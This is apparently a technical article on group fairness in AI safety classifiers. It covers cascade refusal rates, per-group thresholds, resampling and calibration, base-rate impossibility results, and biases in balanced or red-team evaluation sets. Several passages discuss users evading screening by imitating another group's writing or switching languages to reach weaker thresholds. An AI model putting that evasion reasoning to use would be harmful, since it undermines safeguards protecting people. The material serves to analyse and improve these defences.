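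In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring messages without blocking any, and flagged 0.05% of requests. The hospital models' false positive rate was almost 900 times that flag rate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. The new design probably explains little of this drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04%. Differences in thresholds, training data and traffic could explain most of the rest.

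These figures are shares of all traffic, but harmful requests are so rare that the false positive rate can't be much higher. Neither paper reports rates by group. In the 2025 sample, 0.38% is 19 conversations, far too few to break down by language or occupation.

A low overall rate can also come almost entirely from one group. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that restrictions on using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If such work made up 0.3% of traffic (an invented figure), the restrictions would affect about one in ten requests for it.

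Biology shows the same concentration. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and even after the August 2026 update it still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests that triggered its safeguards. Much of this is policy rather than classifier error, but scientists still face a much higher refusal rate than the average user.

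### Equal at one threshold, unequal at another

Suppose a classifier's scores for benign messages are normally distributed in each of two groups. In group A the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In group B the mean is −0.045 and the standard deviation is 1.3, perhaps because the classifier was trained on less text from group B and scores it more erratically. Scores for harmful messages have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

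| Threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | B's rate divided by A's | True positive rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.151 | 44% | 44% | 1.0 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 1.3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.5 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.96% | 7 | 84% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 0.51% | 10 | 76% |

At a threshold of 0.151, which gives the hospital study's false positive rate, the classifier satisfies equalised odds. At 3.29, where group A's false positive rate matches the 2026 system's refusal rate, the classifier flags benign messages from group B ten times as often as those from group A. A small difference in spread that hardly affects false positive rates near the middle of a distribution can change them greatly in the tail. Here, the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above the benign mean in group A, but only (3.29 + 0.045)/1.3, or about 2.57, in group B.

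Among a million benign messages from each group, the classifier would flag about 500 from group A and 5,100 from group B, about ten times as many. Most of the balancing studies subtract one group's error rate from the other's, which would hide this disparity because the difference is only 0.46 percentage points. At strict thresholds, an auditor should report the ratio as well as the difference.

Hardt and colleagues show that groups have equal error rates at every threshold exactly when their ROC curves are identical and each threshold falls at the same point on every curve. This holds whenever the features are independent of group given the label. Without that independence, balancing may equalise error rates at one threshold but not at others. Adding a constant to one group's scores has the same limitation. Lowering all of group B's scores by 0.94, for example, would equalise the false positive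 rates at a threshold of 3.29, but at 0.151 they would be 44% in group A and 19% in group B.

### Two-stage cascades

Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so the 2026 system uses a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, the small classifier is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of internal numbers that Claude has already produced while writing an answer, so it adds almost no compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes both the prompt and the answer as input. Since the whole system refused 0.05% of traffic, it refused about 0.9% of what the probe escalated.

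For a benign message from a given group, the chance of refusal is

P(refused) = P(escalated) × P(refused | escalated).

Gaps between groups therefore multiply across the two stages. Suppose the probe escalates 5% of benign messages from group A and 10% from group B, and the system then refuses 0.8% of the escalated benign messages from group A and 2.4% of those from group B. Overall, the system refuses 0.04% of group A's benign messages and 0.24% of group B's, so a twofold gap in escalation and a threefold gap in refusal produce a sixfold gap. A developer could easily overlook the gap in escalation, because escalation alone doesn't inconvenience the user.

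The second gap has to be measured on the benign messages that the first stage escalated. A developer who tested the second classifier on all benign messages and multiplied the two gaps could get the wrong answer, because the extra messages escalated from group B might be easy ones that the second stage clears. If the second stage refused only 0.4% of group B's escalated messages, both groups would have the same overall refusal rate of 0.04%.

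In this system, though, the probe also influences the second decision. Both stages produce scores in log-odds, and the final score for an escalated exchange is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe scores a group's benign messages 1 point too high, their final scores are 0.55 too high even when the second classifier treats the groups alike. This bias makes the messages more likely to be escalated and, once escalated, more likely to be refused.

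An earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues gives some evidence of such a bias. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and found that the probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. They give no figures, but the result shows that classifiers with the same overall refusal rate can differ in how often they flag requests from one group of users.

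Misses accumulate too, because the system can't refuse an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful messages that reach it from one group and 85% from another, the cascade catches about 90% and 72%. Balancing the second classifier's training data by group and label also becomes harder, because that data should consist of messages that the first stage escalates, and their mix of groups may differ a lot from that of all traffic.

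### What resampling does to calibration

Strict thresholds require scores that are predictable near the top of their range. Two 2026 studies measured how resampling affects scores, but both used tabular data and balanced it only by label, not by group.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients in *Tipping the Balance*. True cases made up about 2% to 35% of the records. They balanced the labels in three ways: copying true cases, discarding other records, and creating synthetic true cases with SMOTE, the interpolation method that Fair-SMOTE extends to groups. Resampling hardly affected how well the models ranked patients. The median change in the area under the ROC curve was between −0.002 and −0.01.

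Resampling made the predicted probabilities much worse. It raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, discarding negative cases raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, while its area under the curve stayed at 0.83. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored about 0.038.

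*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared methods on five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 negative examples for each positive one. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models, which both combine many decision trees, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table gives the average expected calibration error, which is the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen result with resampling is worse than a randomly chosen one without it, minus the chance that it is better.

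| Training data | Expected calibration error | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.052 | – |
| Synthetic positives (SMOTE) | 0.061 | 0.27 |
| Copied positives | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| Discarded negatives | 0.186 | 0.77 |

Weighting the examples instead of resampling them gave an error of 0.058, close to the result for unchanged data. Discarding negatives increased the error most where the labels were most unequal. On a yeast dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Only 34 of the 2,417 examples were positive, so balanced training sets had about 50 rows.

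Liu attributes most of this increase to the tiny training sets, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had an almost identical error of 0.397. But that sample's labels were also artificially balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing. The intercept shift from balancing could produce an error this large by itself. When negatives outnumber positives 70 to 1, balancing the labels multiplies the predicted odds by 70, so a patient or protein with the average risk of 1.4% gets a score of 50%.

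Benign examples outnumber harmful ones in safety data by far more than 70 to 1, so discarding enough of them to balance the labels would leave few examples and greatly inflate the classifier's scores.

### Which distortions can be undone

When balancing changes only a model's intercept, the developer can undo the change by subtracting the shift from every log-odds score. This was almost exactly the case for a logistic regression for coronary artery disease in the study by Andersen and colleagues. About 11.1% of the patients had the disease, so balancing the labels should raise every score by log(88.9/11.1), or 2.08. After the researchers balanced the labels by copying positive cases, the calibration intercept, which is zero when predicted risks are neither too high nor too low on average, moved from 0.05 to −2.08. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme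 nor too cautious, changed only from 1.02 to 0.98. Subtracting 2.08 from every score would therefore nearly restore the original predictions.

More flexible models can respond in other ways. On the diabetes data, SMOTE made an automatically assembled model far too confident, reducing its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17. The model also ranked people less well, with its area under the ROC curve falling from 0.84 to 0.73. Changing the intercept cannot fix either problem.

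Liu tested the subtraction on gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. It didn't help, and calibration error went from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu suggests that interpolation changes what positive examples look like as well as how many there are, while the subtraction corrects only for the number. Another explanation is that the models had barely learned the expected shift, so subtracting it would make their scores too low. On the yeast data, copying positives until the labels were equal raised calibration error only from 0.008 to 0.010, although a full shift would have greatly inflated the scores.

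Fitting a new curve that maps scores to observed frequencies on separate data worked much better. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. Across all five datasets, Platt scaling reduced the error of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

However, neither method helps with unequal error rates if it applies the same curve to everyone, because a rising curve leaves the messages in the same order. A provider that flags the top 0.05% of messages will flag the same ones before and after recalibration, so the gap between groups will stay the same.

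Surana tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by one number chosen on validation data. The best number for all three toxicity models was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Most comments mention no identity, so they largely determine that number, while the weighted model's errors were concentrated in comments that mention one. Fitting a curve for each identity could correct those comments' probabilities on average, but it couldn't distinguish a harmless comment from a toxic one if both scored 0.99.

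Average calibration error also gives almost no information about a strict threshold. If 0.05% of messages lie above the threshold, they can add at most 0.0005 to the expected calibration error, even if all their scores are completely wrong.

### A separate threshold for each group

The main alternative to balancing is to leave the training data unchanged and give each group its own threshold. In the two-group example, raising group B's threshold from 3.29 to 4.23 lowers its false positive rate to 0.05%, the same as group A's. But this creates a gap in misses, because the classifier then catches only 41% of harmful messages from group B, compared with 76% from group A.

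Hardt and colleagues' randomised thresholds can equalise both rates by leaving some decisions about the better-served group to chance. To keep the false positive rate at 0.05%, the system must lower group A's true positive rate from 76% to 41%. One way is to flag a random half of group A's messages that score above 3.09. A fixed threshold of 3.09 would flag 0.10% of the benign messages and 82% of the harmful ones, and the random selection halves both rates. The classifier then satisfies equalised odds, but it misses far more harm from group A without treating anyone in group B better. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) calls this kind of result "obviously suboptimal".

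Randomisation is also hard to defend to individual users. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that everyone in the random zone faces the same odds whatever their score, while people with nearly identical scores on either side of its edge are treated differently. In the example, a message from group A that scores 3.08 always passes, while one that scores 3.10 has a 50% chance of being flagged, the same as one that scores 8 and is almost certainly harmful. If the system flips a new coin each time, a user can resend a request until it passes.

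A provider that wants only equal true positive rates does not need randomisation, because an ordinary threshold for each group is enough. In the example, a common threshold of 3.29 already equalises those rates, despite the tenfold gap in false alarms.

Both versions require the group label during screening. A provider could try to infer dialect from the text, but Awasthi and colleagues' proof that the correction won't widen the gap holds only under certain conditions. One is that, among texts with the same true label and true group, errors in the recorded group are independent of the classifier's prediction. If the same words affect both the inferred dialect and the harm score, this condition fails and the correction may widen the gap. Even if the condition holds, the proof doesn't cover group labels inferred during screening.

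Attackers can also exploit inferred groups. In the example, someone from group A who could imitate group B's writing without changing the harm score would face a threshold of 4.23 instead of 3.29, and their chance of being caught would fall from 76% to 41%.

Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, reports more encouraging results on credit card defaults and census incomes. Gittlin used seven types of model to compare group thresholds with two ways of creating synthetic examples, SMOTE and the neural network CT-GAN. Group thresholds scored 1.5% to 4% higher on balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and specificity. For logistic regression on the credit data, balanced accuracy was 0.603 with no correction, 0.650 with SMOTE and 0.687 with group thresholds.

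These gains may have little to do with groups, because one threshold for all groups, tuned for balanced accuracy, might have achieved much of the improvement. Gittlin doesn't test this. Logistic regression trained with SMOTE reached 0.663 when it also got group thresholds, so part of SMOTE's disadvantage came from its untuned threshold. Results for the worst-served group were mixed on the census data, where a gradient boosting model reached 0.774 with SMOTE and 0.753 with group thresholds.

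Balanced accuracy is also a poor goal for screening. In group A of the example, lowering the threshold from 3.29 to 2 raises balanced accuracy from 0.88 to its maximum of 0.98, but the classifier then flags 2.3% of benign messages, about 45 times as many as at 3.29. Gittlin's datasets had only about four negative examples per positive example, and Gittlin acknowledges that more extreme imbalance might change the comparison.

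On toxic comments, Surana's separate thresholds for each identity did little, even for the total error they were meant to equalise. The gap shrank slightly for comments mentioning Christians and men, but grew for those mentioning women and Muslims.

Surana blames benign comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. That explanation fits the weighted model better than the ordinary model, which Surana used to test the thresholds. The ordinary model scored almost no benign comments above 0.9 in the groups Surana checked. Poor ranking within some groups and a shortage of validation comments are more likely causes. A threshold chosen on a few hundred comments can easily overfit them and work worse on new ones.

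Separate treatment is most practical when the provider can verify the group. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards, which works much like a higher threshold for one occupation. Verification can't help in this way with dialects or languages, where the classifier is often poor at ranking harmful messages above benign ones.

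## What equal error rates imply when harmful content is rare

A classifier can still satisfy equalised odds when harmful messages are rare and strict thresholds keep false alarms rare. The true positive rate depends only on harmful messages and the false positive rate only on benign ones, so adding a billion benign messages of the usual kind would change neither rate. It would change precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

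### How rare harmful content is

The best-known public estimates, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), are that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal ideation or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of weekly users were higher, at about 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, because most people who send such a message also send many ordinary ones. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) puts these groups at about 1.2 million and slightly fewer than 600,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

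Anthropic used Claude to rate about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the chatbot distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. The severe forms were about as rare as the signs of crisis that OpenAI counted. The last column of the table shows the precision of a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of true cases and flags 0.05% of all other conversations.

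| Source | True cases | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% | 47% |
| OpenAI | Messages suggesting emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 35% |
| OpenAI | Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations that may severely distort beliefs | 0.08% (1 in 1,300) | 58% |
| Anthropic | Conversations that may severely distort values | 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | 46% |
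| Anthropic | Conversations that may severely distort actions | 0.02% (1 in 6,000) | 23% |

All six base rates are rough. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can substantially change its estimates, and it tolerates some false positives to find more real cases. Requests for help with weapons are presumably even rarer.

Base rates can also differ greatly between kinds of conversation. In Anthropic's data, the rate of disempowerment potential ranged from almost zero in conversations about software to about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. *Who's in Charge?*, the study's paper, also reports much higher rates in personal domains. Neither company's post gives base rates by language or demographic group, so the group figures below are invented, but they are similar in size to the published rates.

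### Precision in two groups

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05% in two groups. The base rate is 0.1% in group A and 0.01% in group B. A million messages from each group would give these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Benign, flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Benign, not flagged | 998,500 | 999,400 |
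| Precision | 64% | 15% |

The classifier satisfies equalised odds because in both groups it flags 1 in 2,000 benign messages and 90% of harmful ones. But harmful messages are rarer in group B, so more than five out of six flags there are false alarms, while most flags in group A are correct. OpenAI similarly notes that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

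To see how precision depends on the base rate p, divide the flagged harmful messages by all the flagged messages:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The ratio of false flags to correct ones is then

(1 − precision) / precision = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR),

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

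If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that a message is harmful. These odds are about ten times as high in group A as in group B. For group B to reach 64% precision while the classifier still catches 90% of its harmful messages, its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.005%, or from 500 false alarms per million messages to about 50.

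### Two impossibility results

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending differed by a factor of about 1.6. Because of this difference, a rating that was equally precise for both groups could not also have had the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both.

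The formula allows one exception, a classifier that raises no false alarms, which has 100% precision in every group even if it misses some harmful messages. A false positive rate close to zero doesn't guarantee precision close to 100%, because precision depends on how that rate compares with the base rate. In the example above, the false positive rate of 0.05% is half of group A's base rate but five times group B's.

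Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, which doesn't depend on any threshold. They asked for three things:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score, t, in every group.
- Benign cases have the same average score, f, in every group.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is that the average of a calibrated score within a group equals the group's base rate, so

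p × t + (1 − p) × f = p, which gives f / (1 − t) = p / (1 − p).

If t and f are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (t = 1 and f = 0). Yu and colleagues' equation for weighted logistic regression has the same form, with the ratio of the weights in place of the odds. Balancing equalises that ratio but worsens calibration.

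Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. They measure closeness by the difference between base rates, so 0.1% and 0.01% count as nearly equal because they are 0.09 percentage points apart. This version of the theorem therefore rules out very little when harmful content is rare. Chouldechova's formula is more informative in this case because it uses the ratio of the odds, which is about ten for these base rates.

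### When equal false positive rates resemble demographic parity

A group's flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

As the base rate p approaches zero, the last term disappears and the flag rate approaches the false positive rate. Demographic parity requires equal flag rates, so for very rare harms it is almost equivalent to requiring equal false positive rates, which is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. The table shows this for a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%.

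| Base rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.140% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.059% | 15% |
| 0.001% | 0.051% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.050% | 0.2% |

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that under equalised odds, the gap between two groups' flag rates equals (TPR − FPR) times the gap between their base rates. For groups A and B, the gap in flag rates is about 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.08 percentage points, but the classifier still flags group A's messages at 2.4 times the rate of group B's. The two flag rates are close in relative terms only when the base rates are far below the false positive rate, so that nearly all flags are false alarms. A perfect classifier would flag group A's messages at ten times the rate of group B's, however rare harmful content became.

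If auditors know that most flags in every group are false alarms, they can roughly compare false positive rates by comparing flag rates, without labelling millions of benign messages. But flag rates then contain almost no information about how many harmful messages the classifier misses. Suppose 0.001% of messages are harmful in each of two languages, and the classifier catches 90% of them in one language and 10% in the other. With a false positive rate of 0.05% in both, the flag rates would be 0.0509% and 0.0501%.

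### How averages hide unequal false alarms

Average odds difference, one of the measures that Yu and colleagues use, is half the gap between the groups' sums of true and false positive rates. Consider a classifier with these error rates:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 91% | 0.05% | 91.05% |
| Group D | 90% | 1.05% | 91.05% |

The average odds difference is exactly zero, yet the classifier serves group D worse than group C on both error rates. It flags benign messages from group D 21 times as often (10,500 per million, compared with 500) and catches slightly less of the harm in that group.

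The two gaps cancel because the measure was designed to detect whether a classifier favours one group by giving it more positive predictions. In lending, where a positive prediction means a loan, approving extra bad applicants from a group can offset rejecting good ones from the same group, but in screening, a false alarm for a benign user doesn't make up for a missed attack.

Averaging the absolute gaps, as Dablain and colleagues did, stops them from cancelling out but still hides the ratio. The average absolute gap here is one percentage point. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% for each group and true positive rates of 91% and 89% would have the same average, even though benign users in both groups are equally likely to be flagged.

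McNamara's definition of approximately equalised odds is better suited to rare flags because its tolerance is relative. Each group's error rates must lie within a chosen percentage of the overall rates. If groups C and D have equal numbers of benign messages, the overall false positive rate is 0.55%, with one group's rate 91% below it and the other's 91% above. If they have equal numbers of harmful messages, their true positive rates lie within 1% of the overall rate.

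### What should be equal?

Since base rates differ, a provider has to choose what to equalise. Suppose that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for benign messages and 4.57 for harmful ones. A threshold of 3.29 then flags 90% of harmful messages and 0.05% of benign ones, as in the example. The table keeps this threshold for group A and shows three ways to set group B's. "Risk at the threshold" is the chance that a message scoring exactly at the threshold is harmful.

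| | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.29 | 90% | 0.050% | 64% | 9% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 3.29 | 90% | 0.050% | 15% | 1% |
| Group B, equal risk at the threshold | 3.79 | 78% | 0.007% | 51% | 9% |
| Group B, equal precision | 3.94 | 74% | 0.004% | 64% | 16% |

The argument for equal error rates starts with fairness to benign users. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if benign members of one group get higher scores than benign members of another, they have done nothing to deserve them. With equal risk at the threshold, the classifier would flag benign users in group A about seven times as often as those in group B, only because other people in group A misuse the system more. Chouldechova illustrates the effect on people using a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest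 allowed sentence and low-risk defendants the shortest. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences is then the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

By the same reasoning, unequal false positive rates matter more when a flag has worse consequences. According to Anthropic, when Claude.ai's self-harm classifier flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with helplines and other support. An unnecessary banner does the user little harm. A flag can also lead to a closed account or, in the most serious cases, a referral to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

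Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that a false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose people in group B send another million messages asking for recipes, and the classifier flags none of them. Group B's false positive rate halves, but the classifier still flags the same 500 benign messages. A provider could also equalise false positive rates by making its predictions worse. In COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants by ignoring more and more information about who was likely to reoffend. The rates became equal when the area under the ROC curve for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

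Equal precision matters most to the people who act on flags. In April 2026, OpenAI described how human reviewers examine flagged activity and can dismiss it as low risk. Reviewers who find that 85% of flags in one language are false may start to dismiss the real cases too. Kleinberg and colleagues make a related argument for calibration, which is that decision makers have a reason to treat two groups differently if the same score means different risks in each.

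Human review can keep many false alarms from affecting users. OpenAI has a trained person review every alert before ChatGPT notifies a user's chosen contact about a possible crisis. But reviewers would read about 6.6 flagged messages for every real case in group B, compared with 1.6 in group A. Raising group B's threshold to equalise precision would avoid this extra reading, but the classifier would then miss 26% of the group's harmful messages instead of 10%.

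Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both kinds of equality and argue for treating equally risky people alike. Their argument starts from the costs of each decision. Suppose that stopping a harmful exchange is worth b, that wrongly blocking a benign one costs c, and that a message has a risk r of being harmful. Blocking it is worthwhile when r × b is at least (1 − r) × c, or

r ≥ c / (b + c).

If b is ten times c, the provider should block every message with a risk above 1/11, about 9%, whichever group it comes from. Equal error rates break this rule. In the example, they require the provider to block messages from group B with a 1% risk while allowing messages from group A with an 8% risk.

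Precision doesn't test this rule well either, because it averages over all flagged messages, including those far above the threshold. Group B's precision would be only 51% even though the provider applied the same standard of risk to both groups. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) therefore proposes comparing outcomes at the threshold. If people who score at the threshold have different risks in the two groups, using a common threshold means applying a different standard of risk to each group.

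Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that equal false positive rates can hurt every group. In one of their examples, society is willing to detain four defendants to prevent one violent crime, so the best threshold is a 25% risk. Equalising false positive rates on COMPAS data would move one group's threshold to 17% and the other's to 31%. Courts would then detain some people in the first group whose risk is too low to justify it. If most offenders harm people in their own community, the second group would suffer crimes that detention would have prevented.

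This part of the argument applies better to self-harm than to weapons. Missing a suicidal message mostly harms its sender, but missing a request for a weapon could harm anyone, so the harm from missed weapons requests doesn't necessarily fall on the group that faces the more lenient threshold.

A single risk threshold also needs accurate risk estimates for every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that calibration doesn't guarantee this. If a bank scored applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history, its scores could be calibrated and it could still reject creditworthy people in poor areas. A weak safety classifier could make the opposite error. If it can't tell harmful messages from benign ones in some language, its calibrated scores for that language would all be close to the base rate of harm, perhaps 0.05%. With a threshold of 9%, it would miss every harmful message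 in that language.

The choice between these positions also affects how a developer trains the classifier. Ordinary training suits a single risk threshold, while balancing by group and label suits equal error rates. There is a good case for equal false positive rates in automatic blocking, because a user can be wrongly blocked without any review. A calibrated estimate of risk is more useful for deciding which cases human reviewers see first.

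### When people can switch groups

Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that one threshold may not work when people change their behaviour in response to it. Hospital patients can't change their race to avoid a suicide prediction, but people seeking harmful help from a chatbot can write in another language or style, and translation tools make this easier. In a February 2026 report on misuse, OpenAI says that threat actors seldom limit themselves to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. This is evidence that they switch services rather than languages, but the motive to look for weaker screening is the same.

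Switching also makes estimated base rates unreliable. With equal risk at the threshold, a harmful message has a 10% chance of getting through in group A and a 22% chance in group B. If this difference led half of the people sending harmful messages in group A to move to group B, group B's base rate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.06% and group A's would fall to 0.05%. Group B would no longer have the lower base rate that justified its higher threshold.

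Equal true positive rates remove the incentive to switch, but they don't ensure that the classifier catches much. Compare a classifier that catches 95% of harmful messages in one language and 80% in another with a classifier that catches 70% in both. The second has no gap, but the first is better even if everyone seeking harm uses its weaker language. If a share m of them switch to the weakest group, the classifier catches

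(1 − m) × average sensitivity + m × lowest sensitivity,

where the average is taken over the people who don't switch. With equal numbers in each language and half of them switching, the first classifier catches about 84% and the second 70%. As m approaches one, only the lowest sensitivity matters. The relevant groups are those whose language or style a person could plausibly use, since not everyone can write convincingly in every dialect.

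Lowering the classifier's sensitivity for the best-served group to match the worst, as randomised thresholds do, is a poor defence against people who change how they write to avoid detection. They could already write like the worst-served group, so lowering sensitivity doesn't catch more of their harmful content, and the classifier misses more from people in the best-served group who can't change their writing this way.

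Gaps in error rates still matter for people who aren't trying to avoid detection. Someone in crisis writes in the language that comes naturally. If a self-harm classifier catches 95% of such messages in English and 80% in Hindi, Hindi speakers are four times as likely to miss out on the help it triggers, even though catching 80% might be acceptable as a minimum against attackers.

Lowering the threshold is usually not enough to raise the lowest sensitivity. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 for Hindi in Latin script. If its scores for hateful and harmless cases were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the hateful cases would also flag about 87% of the harmless ones. To avoid this, the developers would need a model that understands Hindi better.

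## What a balanced evaluation set can and cannot estimate

An evaluator needs harmful messages from every group to compare how well a classifier catches harm in each, but ordinary traffic contains very few. Most evaluators therefore use a set enriched with harmful messages, and some balance it so that every combination of group and label has the same number of examples. A balanced set can give accurate true and false positive rates for each group only if the evaluator picks the examples within each combination at random.

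### What random selection preserves

Selecting examples at random within each combination of group and label does not change that combination's error rate at any threshold, apart from sampling error, so each group's ROC curve also stays the same.

Precision and accuracy combine results from several cells, so they depend on the share of examples in each cell. The table shows a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

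| | Harmful share | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 50% | 99.4% | 94.8% | 50% |
| Traffic | 0.05% | 8% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Almost all of the classifier's flags are correct in the balanced set, but about eleven in twelve of the same classifier's flags are false alarms in traffic. Its accuracy is nevertheless higher in traffic, because most traffic is benign and easy to classify.

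Balancing by group also changes the overall error rates. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages in English and 75% in Hindi, and 90% of harmful messages in real traffic are in English and the rest in Hindi. It catches 93% of harmful messages in real traffic, but 85% in a set with equal numbers from each language.

An evaluator who knows a group's base rate can calculate the classifier's precision on that group's traffic from the group's two error rates, but needs a very good estimate of the false positive rate. If the classifier flags 5 of 1,000 benign test messages, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. With a base rate of 0.05% and a true positive rate of 90%, precision could be anywhere from 4% to 22%.

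### When evaluators choose hard cases

Evaluators often give up random selection because they learn more from hard cases. Suppose a missed harmful message is k times as likely to enter the test set as a caught one. Within that group,

measured odds of a catch = true odds / k,

where the odds are the share caught divided by the share missed.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages in both English and Hindi, so the true odds of a catch are 9 to 1 in each language. If missed English messages are nine times as likely as caught ones to be selected for the test set, the measured odds are 1 to 1, or a true positive rate of 50%. If missed Hindi messages are three times as likely to be selected, the measured odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The measured gap is then 25 percentage points, although the true rates are equal. Selection can also hide a real gap, because an evaluator who collects equal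 numbers of caught and missed harmful messages in every language will measure 50% in all of them, whatever the true rates are.

Red teams deliberately choose difficult cases because they look for attacks that work. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected those models to score low. Without its separate safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, and the newer GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. Astra is probably much more robust, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. But the 5.8% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would resist dangerous biology requests from ordinary users.

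A red team could create false gaps between groups in the same way. If its members refine their attacks in English and then translate them, the English versions will exploit the classifier's weaknesses more precisely than the translations will. English could then appear the least protected language.

Selecting evaluation data by the classifier's own score can inflate its measured true positive rate. If reviewers label only flagged messages, every harmful message they find is one the classifier caught, so the measured rate is 100% in every group.

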